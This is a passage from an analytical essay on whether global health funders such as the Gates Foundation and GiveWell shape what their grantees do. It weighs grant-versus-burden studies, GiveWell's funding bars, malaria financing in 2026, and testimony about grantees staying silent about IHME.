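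A Lancet editorial in the same issue, *What has the Gates Foundation done for global health?* (2009), claimed that the study robustly showed that the grants "do not reflect the burden of disease endured by those in deepest poverty". The paper is much more tentative. McCoy and colleagues took what they called a "cursory look" at WHO's burden figures and noticed that the foundation favoured HIV and malaria over maternal health and mental illness, which accounted for five of the ten leading causes of ill health among women aged 15 to 44 in poorer countries. They didn't calculate the burden on the poorest people, and they pointed out that the foundation might be filling gaps left by other donors.

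Nine malaria researchers with large Gates Foundation grants objected to the analysis in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* (Targett, Alonso and colleagues, 2009). They wrote that ignoring the money recipients pass on to others was a serious flaw. The analysis had credited six of their programmes to European or American institutions, although most of the money in each went to developing countries. They also rejected the analysis's suggestion that the foundation awarded grants through personal networks, and said the foundation's reviews had been rigorous.

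The grantees who objected were right about sub-recipients, as McCoy and colleagues had already conceded, so the 82% figure is a poor guide to where the money ended up. But their objection doesn't affect the split between diseases, since a malaria grant passed on to an African institute is still a malaria grant. It's also hard to know how much weight to give grantees' defence of their funder. The foundation itself declined The Lancet's invitation to respond.

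### Dollars per year of healthy life

A year earlier, Sridhar and Batniji (2008), in *Misfinancing global health*, had made a more direct comparison. They classified 1,006 grants and loans from 2005 by four donors (the World Bank, the US government, the Global Fund and the Gates Foundation) and set the money against deaths and DALYs in low- and middle-income countries in 2001. Together the donors spent $1,029 for each death from HIV/AIDS and $3.21 for each death from non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer. Nearly two thirds of the HIV money came from the US government, so the totals say little about the Gates Foundation. Dividing the foundation's own spending by the burden gives:

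| Area | Gates Foundation, 2005 ($ million) | Burden (million DALYs) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 239.7 | 39.9 | 6.01 |
| Vaccines not counted elsewhere | 191.4 | 43.2 | 4.43 |
| HIV/AIDS | 119.3 | 70.8 | 1.69 |
| Tuberculosis | 41.9 | 35.9 | 1.17 |
| Maternal health and family planning | 29.6 | 26.4 | 1.12 |
| Nutrition | 15.7 | 29.6 | 0.53 |
| Child health, excluding vaccines | 14.4 | 132.2 | 0.11 |
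| Injuries | 0 | 155.9 | 0 |
| Non-communicable diseases | 0 | 678.8 | 0 |

The categories overlap, and vaccines have their own row, which makes child health look more neglected than it was. About 60% of the foundation's money that year went to research, which may not reduce disease burden for a decade. Even so, malaria received about five times as much per DALY as tuberculosis, and the largest category received nothing.

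The two studies can test whether the foundation spent in line with a kind of estimate that it had reportedly decided early on to use. Neither tested numbers that the foundation had paid for, because IHME's first edition of the GBD did not appear until 2012, according to Tichenor and Sridhar. The earlier figures came from WHO and its partners.

### Later studies of health aid

Once IHME had new estimates, its own researchers tested whether aid followed disease burden. *Regional variation in the allocation of development assistance for health* (Hanlon, Graves and colleagues, 2014) divided health aid by DALYs for each region of the world. The researchers expected little variation, but between 2006 and 2010 aid ranged from $16 to $78 per DALY across regions. For malaria alone it ranged from $62 to $36,030, and for HIV/AIDS from $174 to $749, though the variation for HIV/AIDS had fallen by more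 than half since the early 1990s. They concluded that donors had "not been particularly sensitive to disease burdens", and recommended that donors use the new burden data. They were recommending IHME's own product, but their finding suggests that it had had little influence on donors until then.

*The relationship between burden of childhood disease and foreign aid* similarly found that newborn conditions and vaccine-preventable diseases caused the most harm to children but received less money than malnutrition, diarrhoea or HIV. But *Association between Development Assistance for Health and Disease Burden* compared the aid countries received for HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria from 2005 to 2017 with their burdens of those diseases, and concluded that donors had targeted it well.

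The largest study helps explain the disagreement. In *Tracking funding disparities in global health aid with machine learning*, Stürenburg, Forster and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 3.7 million aid projects from 2000 to 2022 into 17 disease categories, and checked its classifications against 2,060 projects labelled by hand. They found about $332 billion of aid for specific diseases. For each disease, they ranked countries by aid per person and by burden, then measured how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relationship. The result was 0.71 for HIV and other sexually transmitted infections and 0.78 for malaria and neglected tropical diseases. Aid matched burden much less closely across diseases. HIV and other sexually transmitted infections accounted for 6% of the burden and 34% of the aid, while non-communicable diseases accounted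 for 59.5% of the burden and 2.5% of the aid.

So donors seem to choose diseases for reasons other than burden, then send the money for each disease roughly where people have it. This is compatible with Hanlon and colleagues' very wide range for malaria, because the rankings of aid and burden can match even when aid is far from proportional to burden. Suppose three countries have burdens of 100, 10 and 1, and receive 12, 11 and 10 units of aid. The rankings agree perfectly, but the third country gets over 80 times as much aid per unit of burden as the first. Hanlon and colleagues' highest malaria figure came from Europe and central Asia, where the burden they divided by was very small.

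I would be a mistake to credit the GBD with the good match between countries.

Aid officials could learn about southern Africa's HIV epidemic without a global model. Stürenburg and colleagues also used recent GBD estimates for the whole period, so a donor deciding in 2005 could not have seen the figures they used for that year.

Mental illness is a better test of the influence of burden estimates, because it barely shows up in death counts. According to Tichenor and Sridhar, the DALY's creators wanted to draw attention to conditions that disable people without killing them. Yet by 2013 donors were spending $144 per DALY on HIV/AIDS and only $0.85 on mental health, according to a *Correction* (2017) to a study of mental health aid. The mental health figure had risen from $0.19 in 1995, so the estimates may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't bring in much money.

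All of this describes aid before the large cuts of 2025. According to *Tracking development assistance for health, 1990–2030*, those cuts reduced aid to levels last seen about 15 years earlier.

### Why a mismatch proves little

How much good a dollar can do depends on more than a disease's burden. *On the Unfairness of the 'Fair-share Principle' for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) criticises the idea that each disease should get research money in proportion to the suffering it causes. Back and neck pain accounted for 3.37% of the world's DALYs in 2019, and malaria and tuberculosis together for 3.8%. Proportional funding would treat the two pairs almost equally, although malaria and tuberculosis do far more harm to each person who has them. It would also ignore cost. Wang adds that the GBD assigns harm to diseases rather than to underlying causes such as poverty, so a funder that followed it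 closely would neglect research on those causes.

A donor that wanted to prevent as much ill health as possible would spend where each dollar prevents the most, not in proportion to burden. If disease A causes 10 million DALYs that cost $50 each to prevent, and disease B causes 1 million that cost $10 each, a donor with $10 million could prevent 1 million DALYs by spending it all on B. Splitting the money in proportion to burden would prevent only about 273,000.

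A successful programme can also create a mismatch between spending and disease burden. The burden data that Sridhar and Batniji used recorded no polio deaths in low- and middle-income countries in 2001, but the four donors they studied spent $214 million on polio in 2005. Vaccination had kept deaths that low, which makes the spending look absurd per death. Sridhar and Batniji recognised the general problem and treated a perfect match between spending and burden as a baseline for comparison rather than an ideal. Stürenburg and colleagues likewise call burden a reference point and decline to describe a mismatch as misallocation.

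This objection seems right to me as far as it goes,

 

but it also means that these tests can't settle much. A mismatch is consistent with a donor that used burden estimates alongside costs, and a match is consistent with a donor that never opened the GBD. Hanlon and colleagues' comparison of regions within one disease is the most informative, because the cost of treating the same disease should vary less than the cost of treating different ones.

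The Gates Foundation does not publish the reasoning behind its grants. McCoy and colleagues could not establish how it solicited, judged and funded proposals, and during their study some grants disappeared from its website and others changed in value. The Lancet quoted the foundation's first guiding principle, that it is "driven by the interests and passions of the Gates family". The database entry for a malaria grant would look the same whether the grant reflected a GBD estimate, a promising vaccine or one of those passions.

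### GiveWell's 2025 grants

GiveWell publishes much more of its reasoning, so readers can compare its grants directly with its estimates. In its 2025 accounting year, GiveWell generally considered only programmes it rated at least 8 times as good as its benchmark, and it estimates that the average dollar it granted did 16 times as much good as the benchmark. The breakdown leaves out some smaller grants for which its staff made no formal estimate.

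Malaria programmes received 39% of the money, according to GiveWell. Vaccination received 12%, malnutrition treatment 9%, water 8%, and vitamin A and iron programmes 7% each. Programmes to raise incomes received 3%, roughly what one would expect from GiveWell's moral weights.

GiveWell would look worse than the Gates Foundation by the standard of the aid studies, which is how closely spending matches burden. GiveWell spent 39% of its money on malaria alone, while malaria and neglected tropical diseases together make up about 5% of the global burden. Yet GiveWell demonstrably uses the GBD, so a funder can rely heavily on burden estimates even if its spending doesn't match burden.

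The close fit between GiveWell's grants and its own model is less impressive than it sounds, because the same staff produce the estimates and recommend the grants. If they liked a programme for other reasons, they could settle an uncertain input in its favour, and the grant would still appear above the bar. GiveWell also makes some grants to improve the model, such as $545,780 to Johns Hopkins University to estimate what children die of in different parts of Nigeria.

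Nor does the model determine how much each charity gets. GiveWell's annual figures for its four top charities' main programmes, from GiveWell for 2023, GiveWell for 2024 and GiveWell for 2025, vary a great deal:

| Charity and programme | 2023 ($ million) | 2024 ($ million) | 2025 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against Malaria Foundation, nets | 32 | 150 | 55 |
| Malaria Consortium, seasonal preventive drugs | 27 | 87 | 20 |
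| Helen Keller Intl, vitamin A | 18 | 54 | 28 |
| New Incentives, payments for vaccination | 25 | 12 | 22 |

The four programmes' share of GiveWell's money fell from 76% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. GiveWell attributes this to how much funding the charities needed that year, and says its view of their quality had not meaningfully changed. It also counts a multi-year grant entirely in the year it commits the money, which exaggerates the changes from year to year. GiveWell uses its estimate to decide whether a programme is eligible, and bases the amount partly on the charity's plans and other funding.

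Malaria Consortium's total fell much less than its row suggests. In January 2026, the last month of the accounting year, GiveWell granted it $62.6 million for nets in four Nigerian states, bringing its total for the year to about $88 million. Helen Keller Intl received about $37 million, including grants for its other programmes.

These amounts don't show how dependent the charities are, because GiveWell's annual report does not list each charity's total income. A $20 million grant could be most of one charity's budget and a small part of another's, and only the first charity would have much reason to fear a disagreement with its funder. GiveWell did ask the Against Malaria Foundation and two other charities for their total 2019 revenue, but it did so to check whether it was undercounting the donations it had influenced. Undercounting is still likely, since GiveWell cut back its tracking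 of direct donations in 2025. New Incentives' shaky finances in 2016 are better evidence of dependence than any figure in the table.

### From grants to grantees

A grant database records what a funder paid for, but not whether the funder changed a grantee. Showing that would require data on the grantee's spending on each programme before and after the grant, including money from all other sources. None of the aid studies has this data. A charity would look the same in the grant records whether it had come to believe in malaria nets, had always believed in them, feared losing its grant or had read the same GBD tables as the funder.

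Some entries fit selection better than persuasion. With the Gates Foundation's help, PATH's annual spending grew from less than $20 million to more than $150 million in a decade, and McCoy and colleagues wondered whether such organisations were more agents of the foundation than independent grantees. New entrants have also changed GiveWell's group of grantees, which grew from 34 organisations in 2024 to 67 in 2025.

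Correlations are more useful for judging whether a grantee had a financial reason to care about a number. That reason looks weak for burden estimates, since a health charity that took up depression because of the GBD would have found very little donor money available for it. The reason is strong for GiveWell's estimates, because a programme rated well below its funding bar would normally get nothing. In November 2025 GiveWell gave the cash-transfer charity GiveDirectly $4.6 million to pilot versions of its programme that might clear the bar. GiveDirectly could take that money and redesign its transfers without agreeing with GiveWell about how much income is worth.

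## What organisations did when an estimate or threshold changed

An outsider can learn little from a charity's agreement with its funder year after year, and more from what the charity does when the funder changes a number, because it must then either respond or carry on as before.

When GiveWell revises an estimate because of new evidence, the charity can read that evidence too, so both may change their minds for the same reason. A change in the funding bar or in a list's criteria avoids that problem.

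None of the cases below is a proper experiment. Charities often hear about a change before the public does, several things change in the same year, and there is rarely a comparison group of similar organisations whose ratings stayed the same. Comparing charities just above and just below GiveWell's bar (a regression discontinuity design) could in principle provide one, but it would work badly here. Nobody can really tell a programme at 5.9 times the benchmark from one at 6.1 times, so money would be the likely reason if their outcomes later differed. However, few programmes fall that close to the bar, and GiveWell relies on other considerations when they do.

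### Five programmes leave the top charity list

In August 2022 GiveWell removed GiveDirectly's cash transfers and four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. Evidence Action, Sightsavers, the END Fund and the SCI Foundation ran the deworming programmes.

GiveWell's *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* sets out new rules for top charities. A programme qualified only if GiveWell had directed at least $10 million to it in one grant, or $20 million in several, had supported it for at least a year, and thought it very likely to do a lot of good. Deworming failed the last condition, because GiveWell's case for it rests on a small chance that cheap pills lead to much higher incomes years later. GiveDirectly failed because a top charity also needed a use for more money that cleared the funding bar, which was then 10 times the value of GiveDirectly's own programme.

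GiveWell said its views of all five programmes had not changed, but it stopped accepting donations for them and referred donors to the charities' own websites. A place on the list had brought charities substantial funding. In January and February 2021 alone, GiveWell directed $80.2 million after reviewing its top charities' needs (GiveWell, 2021).

Some donors thought GiveWell had changed its assessment when it had only changed its criteria. One reader congratulated GiveWell in the comments for finally changing its mind about the evidence on deworming, and a staff member replied that it hadn't. Charities may therefore lose donations because of a change that GiveWell considers administrative.

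Deworming stayed eligible for money from GiveWell's All Grants Fund, which can support riskier programmes. In April 2025 GiveWell granted $1.4 million to extend its support for Evidence Action's deworming work in Nigeria, Kenya and Pakistan. The sums look modest. GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2024* does not list deworming separately in its breakdown of that year's $397 million in grants. The two categories where it would fit best, livelihoods and "other areas", made up 7% of the total, or about $28 million, which also covered other programmes.

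Evidence Action was still deworming children almost three years after it lost GiveWell's top-charity label. This fits selection best, because GiveWell had picked these charities for work they already did, and they had no reason to stop when it reorganised its list. It is weak evidence against the idea that GiveWell's decisions put pressure on charities, because GiveWell had told them they could still apply for grants. Sightsavers, a large eye-health charity with many other donors, had even less reason to worry about losing the label.

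### GiveDirectly keeps giving cash

GiveDirectly is the best example of an organisation that didn't change its work after a poor rating. It had been a GiveWell top charity for years, but as of 2022 GiveWell had directed no additional funding to it since 2015, apart from "incentive grants" that rewarded charities for being on the top charities list. Throughout that time GiveWell told donors that its other top charities did more good per dollar. GiveDirectly kept giving poor people cash and letting them decide how to spend it.

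GiveDirectly raised plenty of money from donors who liked cash transfers for their own reasons, so it may have persisted out of conviction, because it didn't need GiveWell's support, or both. StrongMinds also had other donors, and it kept offering talking therapy after GiveWell compared it unfavourably with bed nets. Both cases fit the prediction that grantees with other sources of income will disagree more openly, but they don't show what a charity would do if GiveWell provided most of its budget.

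GiveWell then revised its estimate in GiveDirectly's favour. In 2022 it was already looking into whether cash transfers helped people who lived near the recipients, and said the answer could change its model substantially. The main evidence came from a trial in western Kenya, in which GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 households across 653 villages. Dennis Egger and four other economists found that neighbours who received nothing also spent more, and that each dollar raised local economic activity by about $2.50 with very little inflation. One of the five, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly.

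In November 2024 GiveWell concluded that GiveDirectly's main programme was three to four times as cost-effective as previously estimated. This is the clearest case of a grantee influencing GiveWell, since GiveDirectly ran the programme and one of its founders helped to produce the research. If GiveWell used its estimates only to control grantees, it would have had little reason to make this revision, especially as it measured all other programmes against the old GiveDirectly figure.

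However, the better estimate brought GiveDirectly little money. Three or four times the benchmark was well short of the 8x bar at the time, and is still short of the current 6x. It would also fall slightly short of Coefficient Giving's bar, which is equivalent to about 4.5x. If GiveDirectly keeps one of the modified programmes it is piloting with GiveWell's money after that money runs out, that would suggest it had come to believe in the change, whereas a return to plain cash transfers would suggest it had run the pilots to get the grant.

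### Evidence Action closes No Lean Season

Evidence Action's No Lean Season programme lent poor families in northern Bangladesh about $20 so that one member could travel to find work in the hungry months before the harvest. The idea came from a 2008 trial in which the economists Gharad Bryan, Shyamal Chowdhury and Mushfiq Mobarak offered households $8.50 for the journey. The offer led about 22% of households to send someone, and consumption rose among the family members who stayed behind.

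GiveWell named No Lean Season a top charity in November 2017. A much larger trial that season found no clear effect on migration or income. A year later Evidence Action and GiveWell agreed that the programme should come off the list, and Evidence Action stopped raising money for it. Evidence Action tried to fix the way it delivered the loans, got another disappointing result, and closed the programme in June 2019. The trials weren't the only reason for the closure, as Evidence Action had also broken with its local partner over alleged financial improprieties.

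Evidence Action and GiveWell were reading the same trial, which Evidence Action had helped to run. That shared evidence is enough to explain why the programme closed seven months after losing its rating, without any pressure from GiveWell. Evidence Action also spent months trying to repair the programme, which looks more like the behaviour of an organisation that wanted to know whether it worked than of one that wanted to please a donor.

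Closing it didn't damage Evidence Action's standing with GiveWell. The grants GiveWell listed in 2022 included $15 million for Evidence Action's programme to screen and treat pregnant women for syphilis in Zambia and Cameroon, and another grant for Evidence Action to develop new programmes. GiveWell estimated that expanding the syphilis work could be around 35 times as good as cash. A charity with several programmes can survive closing a weak one, but a charity with only one may have to close down or start again if it accepts a bad result. New Incentives started again, with a grant that paid to wind up its old work.

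### Charities designed to clear a bar

A threshold can also affect organisations that don't exist yet. Ambitious Impact, formerly Charity Entrepreneurship, researches promising ideas for charities, recruits people to run them and helps them raise their first funding. It grew out of Charity Science, which in 2016 founded Charity Science Health to send vaccination reminders to parents' phones in India. The founders openly hoped that it would become a GiveWell top charity. GiveWell gave it an early grant but never named it a top charity. Another charity from the same circle, Fortify Health, helps Indian mills add iron to wheat flour, and GiveWell has funded it since 2018.

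GiveWell now pays for some of this work itself. It is the only funder of an incubator at the Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI), a large health non-profit. GiveWell's *Clinton Health Access Initiative (CHAI)* (2025) describes CHAI as a "highly-aligned partner" and the incubator as a search for highly cost-effective programmes that could grow. Evidence Action has a similar unit, the Accelerator, which tests whether ideas could be cost-effective and then expands the best, according to its *Inside the Accelerator*. One candidate was preventive malaria treatment for schoolchildren. In October 2024 the staff still had doubts about it, but they were planning a pilot in two Nigerian states because the pilot would be cheap.

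GiveWell's *How We’re Scaling Our Impact* lists "Growing the field of organizations we can fund" among its strategies for expansion. In 2026 GiveWell invited organisations to propose malaria pilots and research. It reviewed more than 100 vaccination proposals and funded 11 new outreach programmes, six of them in the DRC.

This is selection at an earlier stage, since founders may choose an idea because it might score well. Anyone who interviewed their staff would find sincere believers. GiveWell's reasoning may also have persuaded some founders before they started, and a study of grantees would miss this effect of its research.

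The applicants that GiveWell turned down would make a useful comparison group. If most ran their vaccination programmes with other money, GiveWell's influence on what charities do would be fairly small. If most dropped their programmes, they had probably designed them to get GiveWell's funding. Their projects will have differed in quality from the 11 that GiveWell chose, but following them would be more informative than asking the successful applicants whether they felt free to choose their own projects.

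### New money for malaria

The largest recent change was in the amount of money available. In the months after GiveWell lowered its bar in spring 2026, its donors, grantees and partners all announced bigger plans.

| Date in 2026 | Announcement or decision |
|---|---|
| May | GiveWell's bar reaches 6x; it grants the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) $276 million for nets in the DRC |
| 8 September | Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to plan more ambitiously |
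| 22 October | AMF says it could use another $4 billion to $5 billion over six years |
| 26 October | GiveWell announces that it aims to grant at least $2.5 billion for malaria from 2027 to 2032 |
| 28–30 October | The Global Fund's Board approves the Malaria Impact Accelerator |
| 30 November | Coefficient Giving commits $2 billion for malaria; GiveWell and the Global Fund announce the Accelerator's first funding |

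In September, Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) warned that the field might not have enough "concrete, fundable plans" for the billions it expected from new donors. Six weeks later, Against Malaria Foundation's *Closing the malaria gap* (2026) set out a plan to spend $4 billion to $5 billion over six years. It reports that the foundation's annual donations grew from $1 million in 2005 to $347 million in its 2026 financial year. The plan would require $670 million to $830 million a year, about twice the foundation's record.

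AMF was probably responding to its funders' growing budgets, although it may have been working on the plan long before September. Its beliefs about nets can't have changed much, because it was already raising money for nets before GiveWell existed. GiveWell chose AMF for that work, and AMF then grew very quickly.

AMF's figures are also a rare indication of how dependent a grantee can become. Its $347 million includes GiveWell's grant, which makes up about 80% of the total if the whole $276 million for the DRC counts towards that year. The grant is also nearly a quarter of the $1.14 billion AMF reports having raised in its entire history. AMF has hundreds of thousands of other donors, but their gifts would fall far short of paying for a plan of this size. If GiveWell's estimate for nets fell sharply in 2029, AMF would have much more to lose from agreeing with the new estimate than it would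 have had ten years ago.

Some of the money doesn't depend on any estimate of what nets achieve. Coefficient Giving described its increase for 2026 as a "one-off surge", driven mainly by how much it expected Good Ventures and others to give in future, and then committed far more for the next two years. Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that it will receive some of the shares from those investments. AMF's income could therefore rise or fall with technology companies' share prices even if its nets work as well as before.

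### Who decides what the Accelerator funds

The Malaria Impact Accelerator brings GiveWell's bar into a much larger institution, the Global Fund, which is financed by governments and other donors and supports malaria programmes through grants to countries. *Global Fund Board Approves New Financing Mechanism to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026) reports that the Board created the Accelerator to raise substantial extra money and spend it only on malaria. GiveWell had said only days earlier that it was exploring such a partnership, so the two organisations had presumably been negotiating for some time.

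Three parties have a say in what it pays for:

- Countries come first. According to The Global Fund's *Global Fund and GiveWell Join Forces to Accelerate Progress Against Malaria* (2026), the initial funding of nearly $55 million will expand work that countries "have already prioritized according to their needs".
- GiveWell decides whether a programme is cost-effective enough. Reid writes that the Accelerator will support only programmes above GiveWell's bar.
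- The Global Fund's Board approves the investment. It expects to vote on the first one in mid-December.

GiveWell's analysts therefore have something close to a veto, since they both rate each programme and set the threshold it must meet. A health ministry can keep a programme off the list by not requesting it, but it can't get one funded just because it strongly wants it. The veto covers only the Accelerator's money. The Global Fund's regular allocations to countries continue, and a ministry could use those for a malaria programme that GiveWell rates poorly.

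Selection is the obvious explanation for the first $55 million, because ministries had already written down their priorities and GiveWell is choosing among them. The next round will be harder to interpret because officials will have seen which of their requests received money. They could move nets or preventive drugs up the list because the evidence convinced them, or because they want more of the money. GiveWell acknowledges that its malaria spending depends partly on how much countries want the programmes, which suggests that it doesn't expect ministries simply to adopt its priorities.

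This case may at least provide a comparison group, because the Accelerator will concentrate on a smaller number of high-burden countries than the Global Fund's regular allocations do. Researchers could compare the malaria plans that ministries wrote before October 2026 with later ones, both in those countries and elsewhere. If plans shifted towards programmes that GiveWell rates highly, but only in countries where the new money was available, persuasion alone would be a poor explanation, because ministries everywhere can read GiveWell's research. The comparison would need to allow for the chosen countries having more malaria.

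GiveWell is making a similar arrangement with Gavi, the vaccine alliance, which announced up to $214 million from GiveWell for its malaria vaccine work (Gavi, 2026). Gavi was rolling out malaria vaccines before this grant, so the money can expand that work but isn't why Gavi started it.

### A goal instead of an estimate

The Gates Foundation also influenced malaria work by announcing a goal. At a meeting in Seattle in October 2007, Bill Gates and Melinda French Gates called for the eradication of malaria, meaning no cases anywhere in the world. WHO had given up its eradication campaign in 1969, and many specialists considered the idea discredited. WHO's Director-General, Margaret Chan, endorsed the call at the same meeting. The following year the Roll Back Malaria Partnership, which brought together UN agencies, donors and governments, published a global plan with eradication as its long-term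 aim.

The foundation was saying what it wanted, and everyone in the field knew how much money it had. It had not announced a new estimate of how many people malaria killed or how much it cost to save a life. Better tools, including long-lasting nets and artemisinin drugs, gave some reason for optimism but didn't show that eradication was achievable.

A goal of eradicating malaria can lead to different work than an estimate of cost-effectiveness. A funder that tries to save the most lives per dollar will spend in places like the DRC, where malaria kills many children. Eradication also requires finding the last few cases in countries where hardly anyone dies of the disease, which is expensive. An eradication goal gives scientists more reason to develop vaccines that stop mosquitoes from picking up the parasite. Such a vaccine doesn't directly protect the child who receives it, so it would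 look poor in a calculation of deaths averted per dose.

The field's research goals did shift in that direction. In 2006 an international group of funders and WHO published a roadmap for malaria vaccines that concentrated on preventing illness and death. Their 2013 revision added vaccines that reduce transmission. This is one of the better before-and-after comparisons available, because the same group revised the same document, but it can't show how much of the change came from persuasion and how much from money. The foundation was one of the funders behind the roadmap, and a scientist with a transmission-blocking vaccine could both believe in eradication and know that the foundation was likely to pay for the work.

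Others besides the Gateses helped begin the revival. Countries in Europe and central Asia had agreed in Tashkent in 2005 to eliminate malaria within their region. Spending on the last cases there may help explain why Hanlon and colleagues found very large amounts of malaria aid per DALY in that region between 2006 and 2010, although they didn't test this. The foundation was already giving a large share of its grants to malaria before 2007. Its call made an existing ambition respectable and extended it to the whole world.

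WHO later showed some independence. In 2019 its advisory group on eradication supported the aim but declined to set a date, because it thought an unrealistic target could lead to frustration and a backlash. If WHO had been too afraid to disagree, it would have been more likely to accept a deadline.

A goal can also stay the same after bad news that would lower an estimate. When a trial found no benefit from No Lean Season, the estimate fell and the programme closed. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024, more than in 2015, yet the Gates Foundation's *Malaria* still called eradication a top priority in November 2026. That may be reasonable, because the benefits of eradication would last indefinitely and a bad decade doesn't prove that it's impossible. But a grantee who doubts the goal has no spreadsheet inputs to dispute or correct.

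## Testimony, surveys and commissioned evaluations

Several people in global health have voiced doubts about a funder's numbers or goals, though often in private memos or anonymously. Their accounts are the most direct evidence of pressure from funders, because grant databases don't record what people decided not to say. But there are few such accounts, and most of the scholars and journalists who published them were themselves critical of the funders. Surveys reach far more people, but funders usually pay for them and choose the questions.

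### The malaria "cartel"

In February 2008 the New York Times reported on a memo from Arata Kochi, WHO's malaria chief, to the agency's Director-General, Margaret Chan. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008) recounts Kochi's complaint that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because the Gates Foundation's money linked their research funding. Kochi also feared that the foundation was pushing its favoured research into WHO's recommendations and might leave WHO with no role in malaria policy. Fierce Biotech's *Has the Gates Foundation created a malaria 'cartel'?* adds that the memo circulated among the heads of other health agencies, with a request for similar stories.

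A cartel like the one Kochi described can form without threats, through a mixture of pressure and selection. Suppose WHO asks five experts whether to recommend a new preventive drug after a Gates-funded trial. If all five depend on Gates grants, and two of them work with the people who ran the trial, each has a reason to judge the drug favorably. They may also sincerely believe in it, since the foundation probably funded them because they were already interested in that kind of work.

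Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied, "We encourage a lot of external review." That doesn't really answer Kochi's complaint, which was that the external reviewers depended on the same money. A spokeswoman for Chan called the memo the view of one department and said WHO had good relations with the foundation. Chan may simply have disagreed with Kochi, since she had endorsed the Gateses' call for malaria eradication four months earlier, but she also ran an agency with Gates-funded programmes.

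Amir Attaran, a health policy expert at the University of Ottawa, backed Kochi. He also said that the foundation's malaria chief, Regina Rabinovich, intimidated scientists, and that the result was "stomach-churning group think".

Kochi had interests of his own. Foreign Policy Blogs' *Does Gates's Money Buy Too Much Influence?* (2008) suggested that the dispute might be a turf war, with WHO afraid of losing its position as the arbiter of health policy, but added that Kochi could still be right. He was also not always careful with evidence. About two weeks before the memo became public, he had told the New York Times that child deaths had fallen by 50% to 60% in Zambia, Ethiopia and Rwanda. GiveWell's *Malaria “success story” questioned* (2009) quotes the blog Aid Watch, which called the report behind this claim dubious and complained that the Gateses were still repeating the discredited numbers.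 In that case the funder seems to have got a bad number from WHO.

The Gates Foundation had put $1.2 billion into malaria since 2000, so leading researchers with no connection to it would have been hard to find. In 2009, nine of its malaria grantees wrote to The Lancet to defend its reviews as rigorous. Kochi would have predicted such a letter, but honest scientists would also have written it if the reviews were rigorous. Comparing how Gates-funded and other scientists judged the same malaria papers would be a better test than either the accusation or the denial.

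### Staying silent about IHME

The best-known example of silence about a funder's numbers comes from *The IHME in the Shifting Landscape of Global Health Metrics* (2019), by Manjari Mahajan, a professor of international studies at the New School. A UNICEF official who asked for anonymity told Mahajan that criticising IHME in public might alienate the Gates Foundation, which was giving UNICEF millions of dollars for its polio campaign in Afghanistan and Pakistan. "We cannot jeopardize that campaign," the official said.

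UNICEF helps produce the UN's child mortality estimates, which compete with IHME's, so it had the expertise to criticise IHME and some reason to want to. The official kept quiet anyway, to protect money for a campaign unrelated to statistics. This matches the prediction that people under pressure will say one thing in confidence and another, or nothing, under their own names. The official didn't describe a threat, and the foundation may never have known that anyone at UNICEF was holding back criticism.

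But although the pressure affected what the official would say in public, there is no sign that it affected UNICEF's estimates. Publishing a different number is presumably safer than explaining why IHME's is wrong, and UNICEF kept publishing rival figures with its UN partners. GiveWell later used those figures to correct IHME's.

The Nation reprinted the UNICEF quotation in a long investigation of IHME in 2020, so the two publications together provide only one witness. The magazine also reported that scholars call their reluctance to criticise the foundation "the Bill chill". By its count, the foundation had given universities more than $8 billion in two decades, and over 20,000 academic papers acknowledged its funding. Adam Moe Fejerskov of the Danish Institute for International Studies told the magazine that every organisation in global health had some connection to the foundation, most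 likely financial. That is surely an exaggeration, but it helps explain why independent witnesses are scarce.

The phrase was still in use five years later. In Undark's *The Gates Foundation’s Global Reach Expands, to Mixed Reviews* (2025), the political scientist Jeremy Youde suggests that the chill may partly explain why so many health experts praise the foundation in public. By then the foundation had become WHO's largest funder because the United States was leaving the organization.

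A chilling effect is hard to prove from praise or silence, since contented grantees also praise their funder and people with no complaint also say nothing. Looking at who criticises openly is more useful. Mathers criticised IHME by name in The Nation after he had left WHO and become a private consultant. The Nation found that the chilling effect didn't reach far into the social sciences, where the foundation gives less money. That fits the prediction that people with other sources of income will disagree more openly, although social scientists may just be more inclined to study power.

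Some critics had closer ties to the Gates Foundation. Sally Stansfield was one of its first employees and by 2008 ran a Gates-funded programme at WHO that helped poor countries collect health data. In an article that Global Policy Forum archived, she asked, "if the Gates Foundation isn't getting it right, what are the controls?" David McCoy, who led the 2009 study of the foundation's grants, still criticises the foundation, although he now works at a UN University institute that has received its money. Every university in Undark's article, including several critics' own, had received at least one Gates grant. A grant to someone's employer gives them much less reason to stay silent than a grant that pays for their own staff.

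People also fear things other than losing funding. One academic asked The Nation for anonymity to avoid provoking Christopher Murray, IHME's director, who in this person's view turned "professional disagreements into personal accusations". An academic could have the same worry about a combative colleague who had no rich donor.

### The foundation's influence inside IHME

IHME is the grantee with the most to lose from displeasing the Gates Foundation. A former employee, again speaking anonymously, told The Nation that the foundation regularly asked for custom charts for Gates's presentations, and that whole teams dropped their other work to make them. The source estimated that the requests took thousands of hours a year and said that staff felt like "consultants for the Gates Foundation".

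Making charts for a donor is harmless enough if the numbers in them are right. The more serious claim is that IHME's scientific methods "were often in service of getting the results we wanted", or the story Murray thought the foundation wanted. If that is true, the funder's wishes affected estimates the whole field uses, even where nobody at the foundation had stated them. However, The Nation printed no example of an estimate that changed in this way, and the claim comes from a single former employee, who may have a grudge. The magazine pointed to flattering research, such as IHME's finding that the foundation's vaccination work had saved 1.5 million children, but vaccines do save many children, so the estimate could also be accurate.

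The documentary evidence is stronger. Through a public records request, The Nation obtained a funding agreement that gave the foundation approval over new hires to IHME's executive leadership team and oversight of press releases about the work it funded, which was most of the institute's research. On its website, meanwhile, IHME promised evidence from a scientific process "unimpeded by political, financial, or other types of interference".

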